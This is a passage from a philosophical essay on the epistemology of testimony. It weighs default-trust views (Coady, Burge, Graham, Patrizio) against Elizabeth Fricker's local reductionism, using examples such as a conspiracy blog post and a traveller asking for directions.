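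According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham replies that this argument does not help reductionists. If freedom makes speakers unpredictable, no amount of evidence about their past honesty would justify trusting them now. If they are predictable despite being free, testimony can be as regular as perception. Christopher Green adds that deceivers can interfere with perception too, for example by putting up fake objects.

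The reply answers the point about freedom, but lying raises a different problem. A liar chooses a falsehood that the hearer is likely to believe and hides whatever would give it away, whereas a mirage looks like water only by accident. The absence of anything odd is therefore fairly good evidence that things are as they look, but weaker evidence that a speaker is honest. Hearers might still have a default right to believe what they are told, but the condition that they have no reason for doubt protects them less well than it protects people relying on sight.

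### Coady's argument from language

Coady's imaginary Martians, whose reports are always false, were meant to show that a language needs a good deal of truth. Set out in steps, his argument for a default right runs:

1. People understand one another's reports in a shared language.
2. Nobody could learn or interpret a language unless the reports people made in it mostly matched the facts.
3. So reports mostly match the facts.
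4. Hearers may rely by default on any source that is bound to be mostly accurate.
5. So hearers may believe reports by default.

The claim about learning and interpreting a language is the step most open to attack. As the case of the lying parents showed, a child can learn to talk from people who are truthful only about what she can see. Coady's use of Davidson also leaves a gap. O'Brien, in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, sets out Davidson's "principles of charity", the assumptions anyone must make to interpret another person, namely that the speaker acts for reasons, that these reasons are rationally related to what she believes, and that most of what she believes is true. These assumptions concern her beliefs, so they can hold even if she is insincere. A spy may have mostly true beliefs and excellent reasons for everything he does, and still tell the enemy mostly falsehoods. An interpreter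 who relies on what people say must also assume that they are sincere.

If Coady is right all the same, anyone who follows his argument has a reason, not taken from testimony, to think that reports are reliable, which is what reductionists ask for. His view remains a default view only because ordinary hearers don't have to know the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Burge and Graham.

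### Burge's argument from intelligible speech

The most ambitious defence is Tyler Burge's paper *Content Preservation* (1993). Graham separates three claims in it. The first is that the Acceptance Principle, Burge's rule that hearers may by default believe what they are told, is true. The second is that this principle holds a priori, meaning that its basis lies in the nature of reason and does not depend on experience. The third is that some of the beliefs people take from others are themselves justified a priori. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, for instance by holding that hearers have a default right only because people happen to be honest.

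Burge's title refers to a comparison with memory. A mathematician relies on memory for the earlier lines of a long proof, but she doesn't treat "I remember proving line 3" as an extra premise. Memory preserves line 3 along with whatever justification she had for it. According to the abstract of *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge thinks the psychological processes behind conversation also only preserve beliefs and add no justification of their own. So if the mathematician tells a colleague the theorem, he may have an a priori justification for it without seeing the proof.

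Most critics have attacked this last result, Graham says. An obvious objection is that the colleague must hear her speak, and must recognise that she is asserting the theorem and not joking, which seems to make his justification depend partly on his senses. But Burge could lose that argument and keep the default right, which he supports as follows:

1. A hearer seems to understand a message that someone presents as true.
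2. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, because it takes a being that thinks and acts for reasons to produce one.
3. A rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth, because reason is a guide to truth.
4. So the hearer may accept the message unless there are stronger reasons not to.

The doubtful claim is that a rational source is a source of truth. A person may have excellent reasons to lie, and a man who hides the faults in a car he wants to sell is not reasoning badly. According to *Conspiracies and Lyes*, this possibility of rational lying is the fundamental difference between testimony and perception or memory. Even when testimony is working as it should, it can be rational for a hearer not to accept it, because it can be rational for a speaker not to say what she believes.

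Burge grants that lying can serve the liar's interests, but he thinks that reason also has a function independent of anyone's interests, which is to present the truth. A liar sets these two uses of reason against each other, so a lie needs a special explanation that a true statement does not. This is close to Reid's comparison of lying with medicine. But Reid was making a claim about human beings that observation could refute, whereas Burge needs his claim to follow from what it is to be rational, and it is hard to see why it should. Perfectly rational traders who cared only about profit would lie whenever lying made them more money. If they were mostly honest, it would be because customers could catch them lying or take their business elsewhere, which is a fact about their market and not about rationality. Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of discussion but concludes that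 Burge has not established an a priori basis for it.

*The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) also objects that Burge's view cannot properly distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. A cardiologist and an actor who plays one on television can recommend the same pill in equally intelligible sentences. Burge can answer that viewers who know he is an actor have a stronger reason not to believe him. But this answer doesn't cover viewers who don't know he is an actor, and the charge of gullibility concerns people like them.

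### Graham's argument from the function of understanding speech

In other work Burge explains entitlement through the idea of a function, and Graham reconstructs the explanation. Take a tick, which has to find its way to blood. We can ask whether it got there this time, whether it did as well as it could in the circumstances, and whether ticks generally succeed. Burge asks similar questions about the human capacities that produce beliefs. A person is entitled to a belief, he holds, if the capacity behind it worked normally on this occasion and is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which it developed. (Nobody judges a heart by how it performs on a shelf.)

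This is why, for Burge, entitlement can survive among habitual liars. It also follows that a brain in a vat, fed imaginary conversations, could be entitled to believe what the imaginary speakers told it. Readers who think justification depends on how things seem to the believer will find this natural, but those who think it should connect people's beliefs to the facts may question the value of such an entitlement.

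Burge insists that the function of forming true beliefs is not a biological one. Graham's own argument, from a 2010 paper on the function of comprehension, finds it in the history of the capacity, much as a biologist explains what a heart is for:

1. A belief has some justification if it comes from the normal working of a capacity whose function is to produce true beliefs reliably.
2. A capacity has that function if it has survived because it produced true beliefs reliably.
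3. The capacity to understand speech and accept what people say has survived for that reason.
4. So beliefs that come from its normal working have some justification, whether or not the hearer has evidence about the speaker.

Graham's historical claim about why the capacity survived is the easiest to question. Accepting what others say also helps people act together and gets children to obey when there is no time to explain. A myth can unite a tribe as well as a true story can. Burge rejects biological accounts for the related reason that nature "does not care" about truth. Graham's claim is much more plausible for practical matters, since people who believed falsehoods about floods or poisonous berries often died as a result. It is less plausible for beliefs about the origin of the world, one of the subjects where hearers most need help from others.

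The capacity could not have lasted if speakers had mostly lied. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, describes Graham's two-part explanation of why they don't. First, hearers filter out reports that show signs of deception, which also discourages lying because liars often get caught. How well people detect lies is a question for psychologists. Second, people absorb social norms of truthfulness, so they are often honest even when a lie would benefit them. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp also appeal to such norms in defending default acceptance. Their idea can be compared to driving through a green light without evidence about each driver waiting at the red one. A reductionist will answer that the driver has seen thousands of cars stop at red lights.

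Graham's conclusion is also fairly modest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he readily allows that testimony gives a belief some ("pro tanto") justification, but is more demanding about when a hearer has enough. This fits Reid's remark about the small native authority of testimony. If a stranger's bare word doubles the odds of whatever he asserts, as the eager gossip's did for an engagement, it raises a claim that was 50% probable to 67% but leaves a very improbable claim very improbable. So a hearer could always give a stranger's word this much weight and still not be justified in believing his more surprising stories.

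The views so far base the default right on the likelihood that what speakers say is true. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this leaves out what is special about telling someone something. A man who tells his friend that a shop is shut gives her his word and takes responsibility for its being true. On their assurance view, as Smith describes it, she is justified by the assurance that a trustworthy speaker has given her. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper receives no assurance and yet seems just as well placed. Smith opens with a case of this kind, in which a customer in a coffee shop overhears one student telling another that the Jaguars came back to beat the Titans. If the student was wrong, only his friend can complain that he let her down. But if the customer knows as much about the student as the friend does, it is hard to believe that the friend is justified in believing the result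 and the customer isn't. A defender can say that the customer is justified in a different way, by treating the remark as evidence. But if that evidence is sufficient for the customer, it is sufficient for the friend too, and the assurance seems to give her a right to complain but no additional reason to think that the Jaguars won.

### The anonymous blogger

Reductionists reply to all these arguments that a default right would justify the beliefs of gullible people. Fricker called it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Patrizio, who defends the default view under the name of liberalism, gives this version of her objection. In March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, Tracy is idly surfing the web and finds an anonymous blogger's post claiming that the pandemic is a hoax, designed to let governments install millions of 5G stations during lockdowns. She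 believes it. Since she has no other evidence about the cause of the pandemic, she apparently has no defeater. The default principle therefore implies that she is justified, even though she seems plainly gullible.

The objection to Tracy is that her way of forming beliefs cannot screen out false reports that come with no warning signs. She does not believe everything she is told, whatever the source. The default principle already rules that out, because it involves ignoring defeaters.

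Anti-reductionists usually reply that defeaters are much more common than the objection assumes. John Greco, himself a moderate anti-reductionist, argues that hearers sometimes need positive reasons, using cases like a murder suspect who tells a detective that he was nowhere near the scene, or a used-car salesman who says that a car has never had a fault. But the detective knows that she is talking to a suspect, and the customer knows what the salesman does for a living. These facts are themselves reasons for doubt, so the default principle does not justify either hearer in simply believing what they are told.

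Patrizio notes that some anti-reductionists think they handle such cases better than their opponents. Suppose the suspect is a distinguished FBI agent who is very reliable about murders. The detective has a positive reason to trust him, but she still ought not to take his word about his own movements. This seems to me a weak objection to reductionism, since the reductionists' principle also requires that a hearer have no undefeated defeater, and the detective has one.

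Patrizio handles Tracy's case with normative defeaters, the ones a hearer ought to have noticed. In his example, a student believes she has a metaphysics class because it is Wednesday, but she hasn't looked at the syllabus, which shows that it is reading week. She has not registered any evidence against her belief, but she should have. The same is true of a sexist scientist who ignores a female colleague when she shows that his hypothesis is false. Tracy could easily have found out that anonymous posts are a poor guide to world politics and that there was plenty of evidence against the conspiracy theory. She had an ordinary defeater if she knew these things and a normative one if she didn't.

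This works for Tracy, and probably for most wild claims online. It also brings the default view closer to reductionism. Patrizio considers the worry that normative defeaters are just those a more vigilant hearer would have caught, and that reductionists always wanted vigilance. He answers that his view still does not require positive reasons. That is correct, but a hearer who must look for evidence before believing an odd claim has much less freedom than "believe unless you have reason to doubt" suggests.

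### A hearer who knows nothing about the source

The reply succeeds because there was evidence against the claim for Tracy to find. Patrizio also considers a case in which she neither had a defeater nor should have had one. He says this would presumably be a world in which anonymous posts were quite reliable and there was no mass of evidence against the claim, and he thinks she would not be gullible there.

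I doubt the inference holds. There may be no evidence against a source because the source is good, or because nobody has been able to check it. Suppose a visitor to an abandoned house finds an unsigned sheet headed "A true record". According to the sheet, a man called Orrin Vale sold forty sheep there in 1871. No other trace of Vale survives, and nothing shows who wrote the sheet or why. The visitor has no defeater, and no search would produce one. I think most people would want her to suspend judgement, or at most to find the sale fairly likely. If she does find it likely, this is probably because she knows something about why people keep records of sheep, which a reductionist would count as a positive reason.

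If the anti-reductionist says that knowing nothing about a source is itself a defeater, then every hearer without positive reasons has a defeater, and the default principle and the positive-reasons requirement imply the same thing in every case. To keep her view distinct, she has to say that the visitor may believe the sheet even without knowing anything relevant about records or the people who keep them.

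Green offers some help with a case about perception, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone is suddenly transported to unfamiliar surroundings and seems to see objects through a window. For all she knows, the window is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without first ruling this out, perhaps hearers don't need to rule out an unreliable speaker either. The comparison is fair, but she has used her eyes and looked through windows all her life. If she lacked that experience too, it would no longer be obvious that she may believe there are objects outside. Cases of complete ignorance are so unlike ordinary life that reactions to them are poor evidence for either side. Lackey's story of a diary dropped by aliens, which belongs with her own theory, comes closest to complete ignorance.

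The most defensible view seems to be the modest one, suggested by Reid and Graham, that an unknown source gives a hearer some reason to believe, but often too little to settle the matter. This avoids the charge of gullibility, but it gives up part of Burge's claim that hearers have a right to accept what they are told.

### Truths gained and errors avoided

In the other half of his defence, Patrizio argues that ways of forming beliefs should be compared by their productivity, the number of truths a person acquires, as well as their reliability, the proportion of a person's beliefs that are true. Critics of the default view consider only reliability. Suppose Randy has one belief, which is true, and Pete has a hundred, of which ninety-nine are true. Pete's way of forming beliefs is surely better, even though Randy's is more reliable. Reductionists have to agree that reliability isn't everything,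 since they don't tell people to withhold belief until they have excluded every possibility of error.

If hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told, they will miss some truths. In one of Patrizio's examples, Sophie is late to meet a friend at a bar and asks the first person she sees whether the friend has arrived. He says no, and she believes him. Patrizio argues that the positive-reasons requirement would deny her this true belief. A reductionist may reply that she does have reasons, because the man was in a position to see and had nothing to gain by lying. But if there are many cases in which hearers lack such reasons and speakers are right, the requirement would still deprive hearers of true beliefs.

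He offers no formula for balancing truths against errors, and says that none is needed. A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Suppose that a hearer receives 100 reports. She has positive reasons to trust 60 of them, and 95% of these are true. She has no reasons either way about the other 40, and 80% of these are true. If she believes only the reports she has reasons for, she gains 57 truths and 3 errors. If she believes all of them, she gains 89 truths and 11 errors. Now score each truth as 1 point and let an error cost some number of points:

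| Cost of an error | Score if she requires reasons | Score if she believes by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 54 | 78 |
| 4 points | 45 | 45 |
| 9 points | 30 | −10 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. If a proportion p of reports from unknown sources is true, and a hearer gains 1 point for believing a true report and loses c points for believing a false one, then believing such reports gains her p − (1 − p)c points each on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so if an error loses 4 points, more than 80% of the reports must be true. Default belief therefore makes good sense for bus times and directions, where mistakes do little harm and strangers are usually right. It makes much less sense for medical advice from strangers. Hearers can usually tell these cases apart, so they do not need a single rule for both.

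Kevin Zollman's computer models, which Patrizio cites in support, point to a different advantage. In these models, people who accept testimony by default end up listening to larger and more varied groups. Those who demand reasons form smaller groups of similar people, and some of these groups are highly reliable while others are highly unreliable. Zollman asked what people should do when they can get only a limited amount of testimony, so his results bear on justification only indirectly. But they do suggest that demanding reasons can keep a person who starts out among unreliable sources stuck with them.

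### Revising the default

Some anti-reductionists now accept that the default holds only in certain situations. Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, presents the problem as a dilemma: learning from others is too hard if hearers always need evidence that is not itself testimony, and too easy if they never need it. Greco's solution is that testimony has two functions. Sometimes it brings new information into a community, as when a police investigator questions a witness or a recruiter questions an applicant. Someone then has to screen the information, and needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. At other times testimony spreads information that the community already has, as when a teacher tells a class that France is in Europe, and the children can believe her without such evidence.

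This fits the examples well, but Croce objects that the results depend on where a community ends. The applicant's former colleagues already know about his previous job, so it is news only if the community is the company that is hiring. If the community is the whole city, a witness who has already told a friend what she saw is only passing information around when she tells the police. If the community is the class without its teacher, the geography lesson brings in something new, and the children need evidence. Greco could let the boundary vary with what people are trying to do, but he would then need a way to fix it without first deciding whether the hearer needed evidence.

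Smith proposes a revision that applies to every hearer. He argues that the absence of defeaters is not enough for justification, and that the hearer must also form the belief "in a right way". Naomi, for example, believes that her class will be cancelled if her professor emails to say that he is sick. A classmate tells her that he has sent no such email, and she concludes that the class will go ahead. She has reasoned badly from a good report, because the professor might have cancelled the class for some other reason. A hearer can also go wrong when a man selling his old kitchen table tells a friend that there is nothing wrong with it, and the friend believes this out of fondness for the seller.

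An anti-reductionist can easily accept this. Smith says that he does not require hearers to have additional reasons, and he suggests that the same condition may apply to beliefs from perception and memory, where nobody thinks it rules out default justification. The amended principle would be that a hearer is justified if she has no undefeated defeater and has formed her belief in a right way. Smith does not commit himself to an account of which ways are right. If one of them is just to take a speaker at his word, the default view survives almost unchanged. But if the right way always includes assessing whether the speaker is likely to be sincere and competent, the amended principle requires much the same thing as reductionists do.

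## Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism

Elizabeth Fricker thinks that justifiably believing what someone says always requires assessing whether they are sincere and competent. In *Against Gullibility* she says that ordinary hearers do this all the time without much effort. They need grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular matter, and they can have these even if nobody could show from scratch that people generally tell the truth.

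### The argument for a presumptive right

Fricker calls the default entitlement a "presumptive right" to trust any speaker. Some of its defenders argue from the nature of language, as Coady did with his Martians. She thinks all such arguments fail, but she leaves them for another occasion and concentrates on one that she finds implicit in Coady's 1973 paper:

1. People can gain knowledge from testimony, and often do.
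2. Hearers cannot generally get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust any speaker.
4. So hearers have such a right.

A sceptic could avoid the conclusion by denying the first step. Fricker accepts that step and thinks any theory of testimony must allow for it, so she argues instead that the second step is false.

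Whether the second step is false depends on what a hearer has to confirm. If she has to confirm that testimony in general is reliable, without using anything she has learned from others, Fricker agrees that the task is hopeless. Every adult acquired her language and her picture of the world partly by simply trusting people as a small child, and she cannot set all that aside to check it. But a hearer deciding whether to believe a neighbour's remark needs to know only whether the neighbour is trustworthy in making it. The argument works only if hearers cannot find out even this much, and Fricker thinks they often can.

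Even if most assertions are true, that does not settle whether a particular speaker can be trusted about a particular claim. She may be emotionally involved in what she is describing, or may have seen it in bad light. Conversely, people notorious for getting things wrong are still usually right about what they had for breakfast or whether they have a headache.

Fricker suspects that anti-reductionists have modelled the problem of testimony on the problem of induction. Every inductive inference relies on a general principle, so anyone who defends inductive reasoning has to defend that principle. Fricker thinks it is a mistake to look for a similar principle behind every belief based on testimony, and to conclude, when nobody can establish one from experience, that hearers must have a special right to believe what they are told. Testimony is one way of acquiring beliefs, and people may have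 quite different reasons for relying on it on different occasions.

Fricker claims only that a hearer *can* have enough evidence to trust a speaker, and she notes that it would be clearly false to say that hearers always do. The evidence must not rest on that speaker's word, but it may rest on other people's, so a patient may trust a surgeon because her family doctor recommended him. Leonard's formulation of reductionism is stricter and would require the patient to be able to support the recommendation from her own experience. Fricker is trying to avoid a special rule for testimony, not all reliance on other people's word.

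### What makes a speaker trustworthy

Fricker defines trustworthiness as whatever a hearer needs to know about a speaker, besides the fact that she said something, to be justified in believing what she said. The definition should require no more than is necessary, and it should describe the speaker. The second requirement rules out the bare conditional "if she says that the team won, then the team won", because a hearer could know it without knowing anything about her.

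A better attempt is "if she *were* to say that the team won, it would be so". Whether this is true depends on how things would go in slightly different circumstances, so a hearer usually has to know something about the speaker's character and situation to accept it. But it doesn't specify what the hearer should look for. Fricker therefore divides it in two: if the speaker were to make the assertion, she would be sincere, and the belief she expressed would be true. A hearer can assess these separately. The division also excludes lucky liars, such as a man who tries to send a rival to the wrong platform but has misread the board and names the right one.

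The divided version still asks for too much, because it requires that the speaker would be sincere whenever she said this. Suppose a boy who constantly makes things up runs in, white and shaking, and says that the kitchen is on fire. His aunt can tell from his voice that he means it this time. She needn't believe that he would never have said it as a joke. Fricker's final definition therefore concerns a single utterance. A speaker is trustworthy in asserting that P if and only if:

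- the utterance is sincere, and
- the speaker is competent about P on that occasion, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert that P, it would be so.

The first condition concerns what the speaker is doing, and the second how good her belief on the matter is likely to be. A speaker can meet both on one occasion even if she is generally unreliable, and a hearer can know that she meets them.

Fricker also warns hearers not to count the unlikelihood of a claim as evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy. They should estimate how trustworthy the speaker was before she spoke, and then weigh her word against their other evidence. Fricker calls a conflict between the speaker's word and that evidence a "Humean collision". Bayes's theorem likewise separates the speaker's trustworthiness from the probability of the claim on the other evidence, as in the example of the birdwatcher and the heron.

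### A default verdict, not a default right

Suppose one customs officer sits with her back to the queue and lets everybody through unless a colleague gives her proof that someone is a smuggler. Another looks at each traveller and lets through those who don't seem suspicious. Neither asks travellers to prove their innocence, and on a quiet day they may let the same people through. But only the second officer assesses the travellers.

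Fricker rejects a presumptive right to trust speakers but accepts some of what she calls default positions. A presumptive right would entitle the hearer to assume that the speaker is trustworthy "without any investigation or assessment", unless the hearer is aware of strong evidence to the contrary. Under a default position, the hearer must always assess the speaker, but may conclude that the speaker is trustworthy if the hearer finds no sign of untrustworthiness.

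Fricker thinks a presumptive right that also obliged hearers to stay alert for warning signs would be a right in name only, because a hearer who must constantly look out for anything that casts doubt on a speaker is already assessing the speaker. The right makes a difference only if it excuses hearers from looking for such signs.

Fricker refuses to excuse hearers because of a general rule of reasoning. If a fair number of things of some kind lack a feature, nobody should infer that one of them has it merely because it is of that kind. For example, knowing only that something is a mushroom is not enough to conclude that it is safe to eat. Everyone knows that people lie and make mistakes, so the mere fact that someone has asserted something is not enough to conclude that it is true.

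The assessment she has in mind is light. She says it would be absurd to demand "MI5-type 'vetting'" of everyone who tells us the time. The hearer has to monitor the speaker, which means that if there were signs of insincerity or error, she would notice them and respond. Most of this happens below the level of consciousness. Asked why she believed someone, a hearer may be able to say only "Well, she seemed perfectly normal". Fricker accepts this answer, provided that the hearer knows that she can tell about such things, even if she doesn't know how. (How well people can in fact tell is a matter for psychologists.)

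What the hearer may conclude when she notices nothing wrong depends on the subject. Sincerity is the default on every subject. Competence is the default only where common sense says that people are nearly always right, such as:

- familiar objects in plain view;
- recent events in the speaker's own life, described in no great detail, such as what she had for breakfast;
- basic facts about herself, such as her name, her tastes and where she works.

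On other subjects people are often wrong, and a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. If a stranger on a train says that he had porridge this morning, the woman opposite is justified in believing him. If he then says that porridge lowers blood pressure, she needs to know something about him first, even though he is obviously sincere.

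This boundary is harder to enforce than it looks. If the man says that he is a cardiologist, his job is a basic fact about himself, so by Fricker's rules the woman may believe him by default. She then has the knowledge of his abilities that she lacked. Anyone could apparently gain the right to be believed about medicine by first claiming to be a doctor. Fricker can reply that the default of sincerity lapses when there are signs of a motive for lying, and a stranger who offers his credentials along with his advice may well have such a motive. This reply helps with someone who is selling supplements, but much less with an impostor who only wants to be admired and whose manner is as relaxed as a real doctor's.

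Fricker justifies defaults of this sort by appeal to ordinary facts about people. She holds that nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere, and that people are nearly always right about everyday matters. Her opponents think that treating people as mostly sincere and correct is part of what it means to ascribe thoughts to them, so these facts follow from how we interpret people. Fricker grants that something like this may hold for an ideal interpreter who knows everything a person ever does, but she thinks it leaves room for a great deal of falsehood and gives little guidance on what to conclude from one conversation. Her defaults therefore hold only where people are in fact mostly honest and competent about everyday matters. They would lapse in a community of habitual liars, where Burge's entitlement could survive.

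### Why did she say it?

Fricker agrees that a speaker's record of accurate reports is evidence, but unlike Hume's wise man, who relies mainly on track records, she gives more weight to an explanation of why the speaker said what she did. In a note she recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected its usual meal on the morning the farmer came to wring its neck. She remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had understood what the farmer wanted.

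Suppose a man has passed on fifty pieces of office news, all of them correct, and now says that his only rival for a promotion is about to resign. His record suggests that he is right again, but a hearer who asks why he said it will notice that, for the first time, he stands to gain from being believed. Asking why can also give a hearer reason to believe a speaker with no record or a bad one, as it did with the boy and the kitchen fire. Fricker thinks that hearers reason like this when a reliable friend claims to have seen flying saucers. They wonder whether she has gone mad, was tricked, is joking or really saw them, and try to decide which would best explain her claim.

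But explanations also need evidence, because it is easy to invent a motive for anybody. A hearer who dislikes the man in the office could have found a selfish reason behind any of his fifty true reports. His record is useful partly because it limits such suspicion. If he had been right forty times about matters in which he had a stake, the suspicious explanation would deserve much less weight. Fricker's ranking is most convincing when the explanation depends on something that was not present while the speaker built up the record.

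Hearers rarely ask such questions consciously, and critics have doubted that what they do instead amounts to assessment. Coady described calling the telephone company because he could not find his bill. An anonymous voice told him he owed $165, and he believed it without thinking about the speaker's reliability. He noted, though, that the sum was within tolerable limits and that the voice did not sound hesitant or suspicious. According to Gelfert's *Beyond the ‘Null Setting’* (2019), Fricker accepted the story as told and claimed it as an example of the unconscious monitoring she requires.

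Gelfert objects that unconscious monitoring is not critical assessment, because a critical judge must be able to examine her own standards. He adds that perception also depends on unconscious processing, so if such processing makes a belief inferential, perception is as indirect as testimony and reductionists can no longer contrast the two. Turner (2021) also notes, in the prize-winning student essay *What is the reductionist position as regards the epistemology of testimonial belief?*, that a hearer who can say only that she "didn't like the look of him" may be expressing a prejudice.

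Fricker can answer that a person may reasonably trust a skill she cannot explain, as a cook trusts her nose to tell her that the milk is off. But the cook soon finds out when she is wrong. A hearer seldom finds out about the lies she misses, so her experience makes her skill look better than it is. Someone's seeming normal is good evidence of trustworthiness only if people who are lying or confused usually seem different, and a hearer's own experience is a poor guide to whether they do.

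### Childhood and maturity

Small children believe what they are told without appreciating that it might be false. Fricker calls this simple trust, and in 1994 she concluded that, on the account of knowledge she favoured, it could not give knowledge. She argued that someone who does not understand that assertions can be false cannot even say "someone told me so" with full understanding, and so cannot defend her belief. In a note Fricker asked whether this was "unkind to children", and answered that developmental psychologists had told her that children learn to lie remarkably early, so the period of simple trust may be short. She also suggested that readers who still find her demands excessive may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification.

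In *Telling and trusting*, a long review of Coady's book, Fricker (1995) distinguished a developmental phase, in which a child acquires her language and first picture of the world by simple trust, from a mature phase, in which the hearer understands what speakers are and how they go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a hybrid view. Adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, while young children are justified as long as they have no reason not to believe it. This view answers the common objection that reductionism would prevent three-year-olds from learning anything from their parents.

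Fricker's exemption for young children also gives anti-reductionists an objection. An adult assesses a speaker using her understanding of human motives, her vocabulary and her general knowledge, and she took much of this on trust before she was five. If she needed no reasons for that trust, her present reasons seem to rest on a default right to trust, which Fricker has only moved from adulthood to childhood.

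Fricker's reply depends on her coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together rather than by resting on a privileged base. An adult cannot justify at once everything she has learned from others, and should not be asked to. She can only examine one belief at a time while relying on the rest. The beliefs she took on trust have also come to form a rich and well-connected view of the world, and the best explanation may be that most of them were true.

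This explanation is plausible for beliefs that adults keep having to act on. It is weaker for other beliefs, because a child raised in an isolated sect can also acquire a well-connected view of the world. The explanation also resembles the global vindication of testimony that Fricker had said no hearer needs, though it starts from inside an adult's beliefs. The line between the phases is also not sharp. A ten-year-old who knows that her friends tell fibs may have no idea that a textbook could be wrong, so she seems to be mature towards her friends and a simple truster towards the book.

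### From true speech to knowledge

From 2006 onwards, Fricker changed her view of what the hearer should assess. She now holds that a person who properly tells someone something expresses knowledge, so a careful hearer tries to judge whether the speaker knows. According to her 2017 chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Receipt of Testimony*, the hearer forms a small psychological theory of the speaker, choosing the one that best explains the evidence, and accepts the assertion only if, on this theory, the speaker is expressing knowledge. Hearers can reach this conclusion because society has a norm that people should assert only what they know. Where people usually respect this norm, if a woman says flatly that the library is shut on Mondays, the most likely explanation is that she knows it.

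The change repairs a weakness in the 1994 definition. Suppose a dream convinces a man that 7,919 is prime, and he sincerely says so. The earlier definition counts him as competent, because the number is necessarily prime and his assertion would be true however he came to believe it. Fricker had noticed that her definition gave bad results for necessary truths and had suggested special restrictions for them. If the hearer instead asks whether the man *knows* that 7,919 is prime, the answer is no. This question is somewhat harder, since the hearer has to consider how the speaker came by the belief as well as whether it is likely to be true.

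In *Unreliable Testimony*, first drafted in 2012, Fricker approaches the subject through reliability. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer could not easily have formed a similar false belief in the same way. False testimony is common, so a hearer can meet this condition only if she has what Fricker calls an effective filter, which would stop her believing any false report she might easily come across. The condition is severe, because if a friend could easily have lied to you, you do not gain knowledge from him even when he tells the truth, unless you would have detected the lie. A hearer who merely has no reason for doubt does not meet it, and Fricker concludes that the usual anti-reductionist principles are too weak to secure this kind of reliability.

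How effectively a hearer filters out false testimony depends on her surroundings. Fricker's example is Ella, a teenager whose friends rarely lie and blush when they do, which Ella always notices. Then her family moves to a city where her new classmates lie often and well, and her skill at spotting lies no longer protects her. She is as careful as before, but she can no longer gain knowledge by believing her classmates in the way she believed her old friends. An effective filter therefore takes more than a hearer justifying her belief by saying that the speaker seemed normal, since Ella could say that with equal conviction in both places. Later in the paper, Fricker doubts that knowledge always requires so much reliability and proposes a modified condition.

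### Asking a stranger the way

The best-known objection to local reductionism involves a traveller in an unfamiliar country who believes a stranger when he tells her that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She seems justified, but the objection is that her evidence about the stranger isn't enough on its own to justify her belief.

Fricker treats sincerity as the default, so the traveller may assume that the man is honest if she is alert and nothing in his manner suggests otherwise. She needs more before assuming he is competent, because the way to a hotel is not on Fricker's list of everyday matters and plenty of people in any street are visitors. But it is common sense that people know their own neighbourhoods, so she needs evidence that the man is local. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hearer is likely to recognise this quickly.

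Kenyon (2013), in *The Informational Richness of Testimonial Contexts*, defends reductionism along these lines. He answers what he calls the Scarcity of Information Objection by arguing that the usual examples only look short of information because philosophers describe them so briefly. He makes the same point about Coady's telephone bill, in a passage that Gelfert quotes. The name of the person who answered hardly matters, because Coady had rung the telephone company, and people who work there can look up bills.

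The traveller also has more evidence than the story mentions. She probably chose a man carrying shopping over one with a suitcase. He could have shrugged or said he was a visitor too, but he answered at once and pointed. He had nothing to gain from misleading her, and it is hard to be mistaken about the location of a building as large as a hotel. She can have all this evidence without knowing how honest people in that country are.

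Her justification would largely disappear if she learned that people there think it rude to admit ignorance and will invent directions rather than disappoint a visitor. A reductionist would say she had been relying on the assumption that people who don't know the way say so. An anti-reductionist would say she had a default right to believe what she was told and has now acquired a defeater. Both views explain the change, so the example cannot decide between them.

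Gelfert thinks the problem is the method. Philosophers of testimony favour examples set in what Jonathan Adler called the "null setting", in which a stranger with no expertise, institutional backing or corroboration makes a brief statement. Asking for directions comes closer to this than almost any other real encounter. The less detail an example gives, the more readers fill in from their own experience, and reductionists and anti-reductionists fill in different things. Fricker herself admitted in 1995 that her intuitions about testimony were "wildly volatile", favouring trust in some cases and suspicion in others.

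Part of the disagreement may also come from confusing justified belief with reasonable action. Walking three blocks takes the traveller little effort, and she will soon see whether there is a hotel, so it would be reasonable for her to set off even if she thought the man only 70% likely to be right. Someone who feels sure that she is justified in believing him may be responding to how reasonable it is to set off, and a reductionist can agree with that without claiming that she has strong evidence.

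Kenyon's reply seems to answer the objection from the directions case. It does not show that hearers always have sufficient evidence, but Fricker never said that they do. If somebody constructs a case in which the traveller really has no such evidence, local reductionists will say that she should not believe what she hears, and few people will firmly disagree.

### Can anti-reductionists require monitoring too?

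Fricker thought that requiring hearers to monitor speakers would separate her from anyone who believes in a default right. Goldberg and Henderson (2006) deny this in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*. They accept that hearers who don't monitor are gullible, but argue that an anti-reductionist can say so too, by adding to the default principle that the hearer must be sensitive to defeaters. The hearer must then have no reason for doubt, and she must be such that she would have responded to one if she had it.

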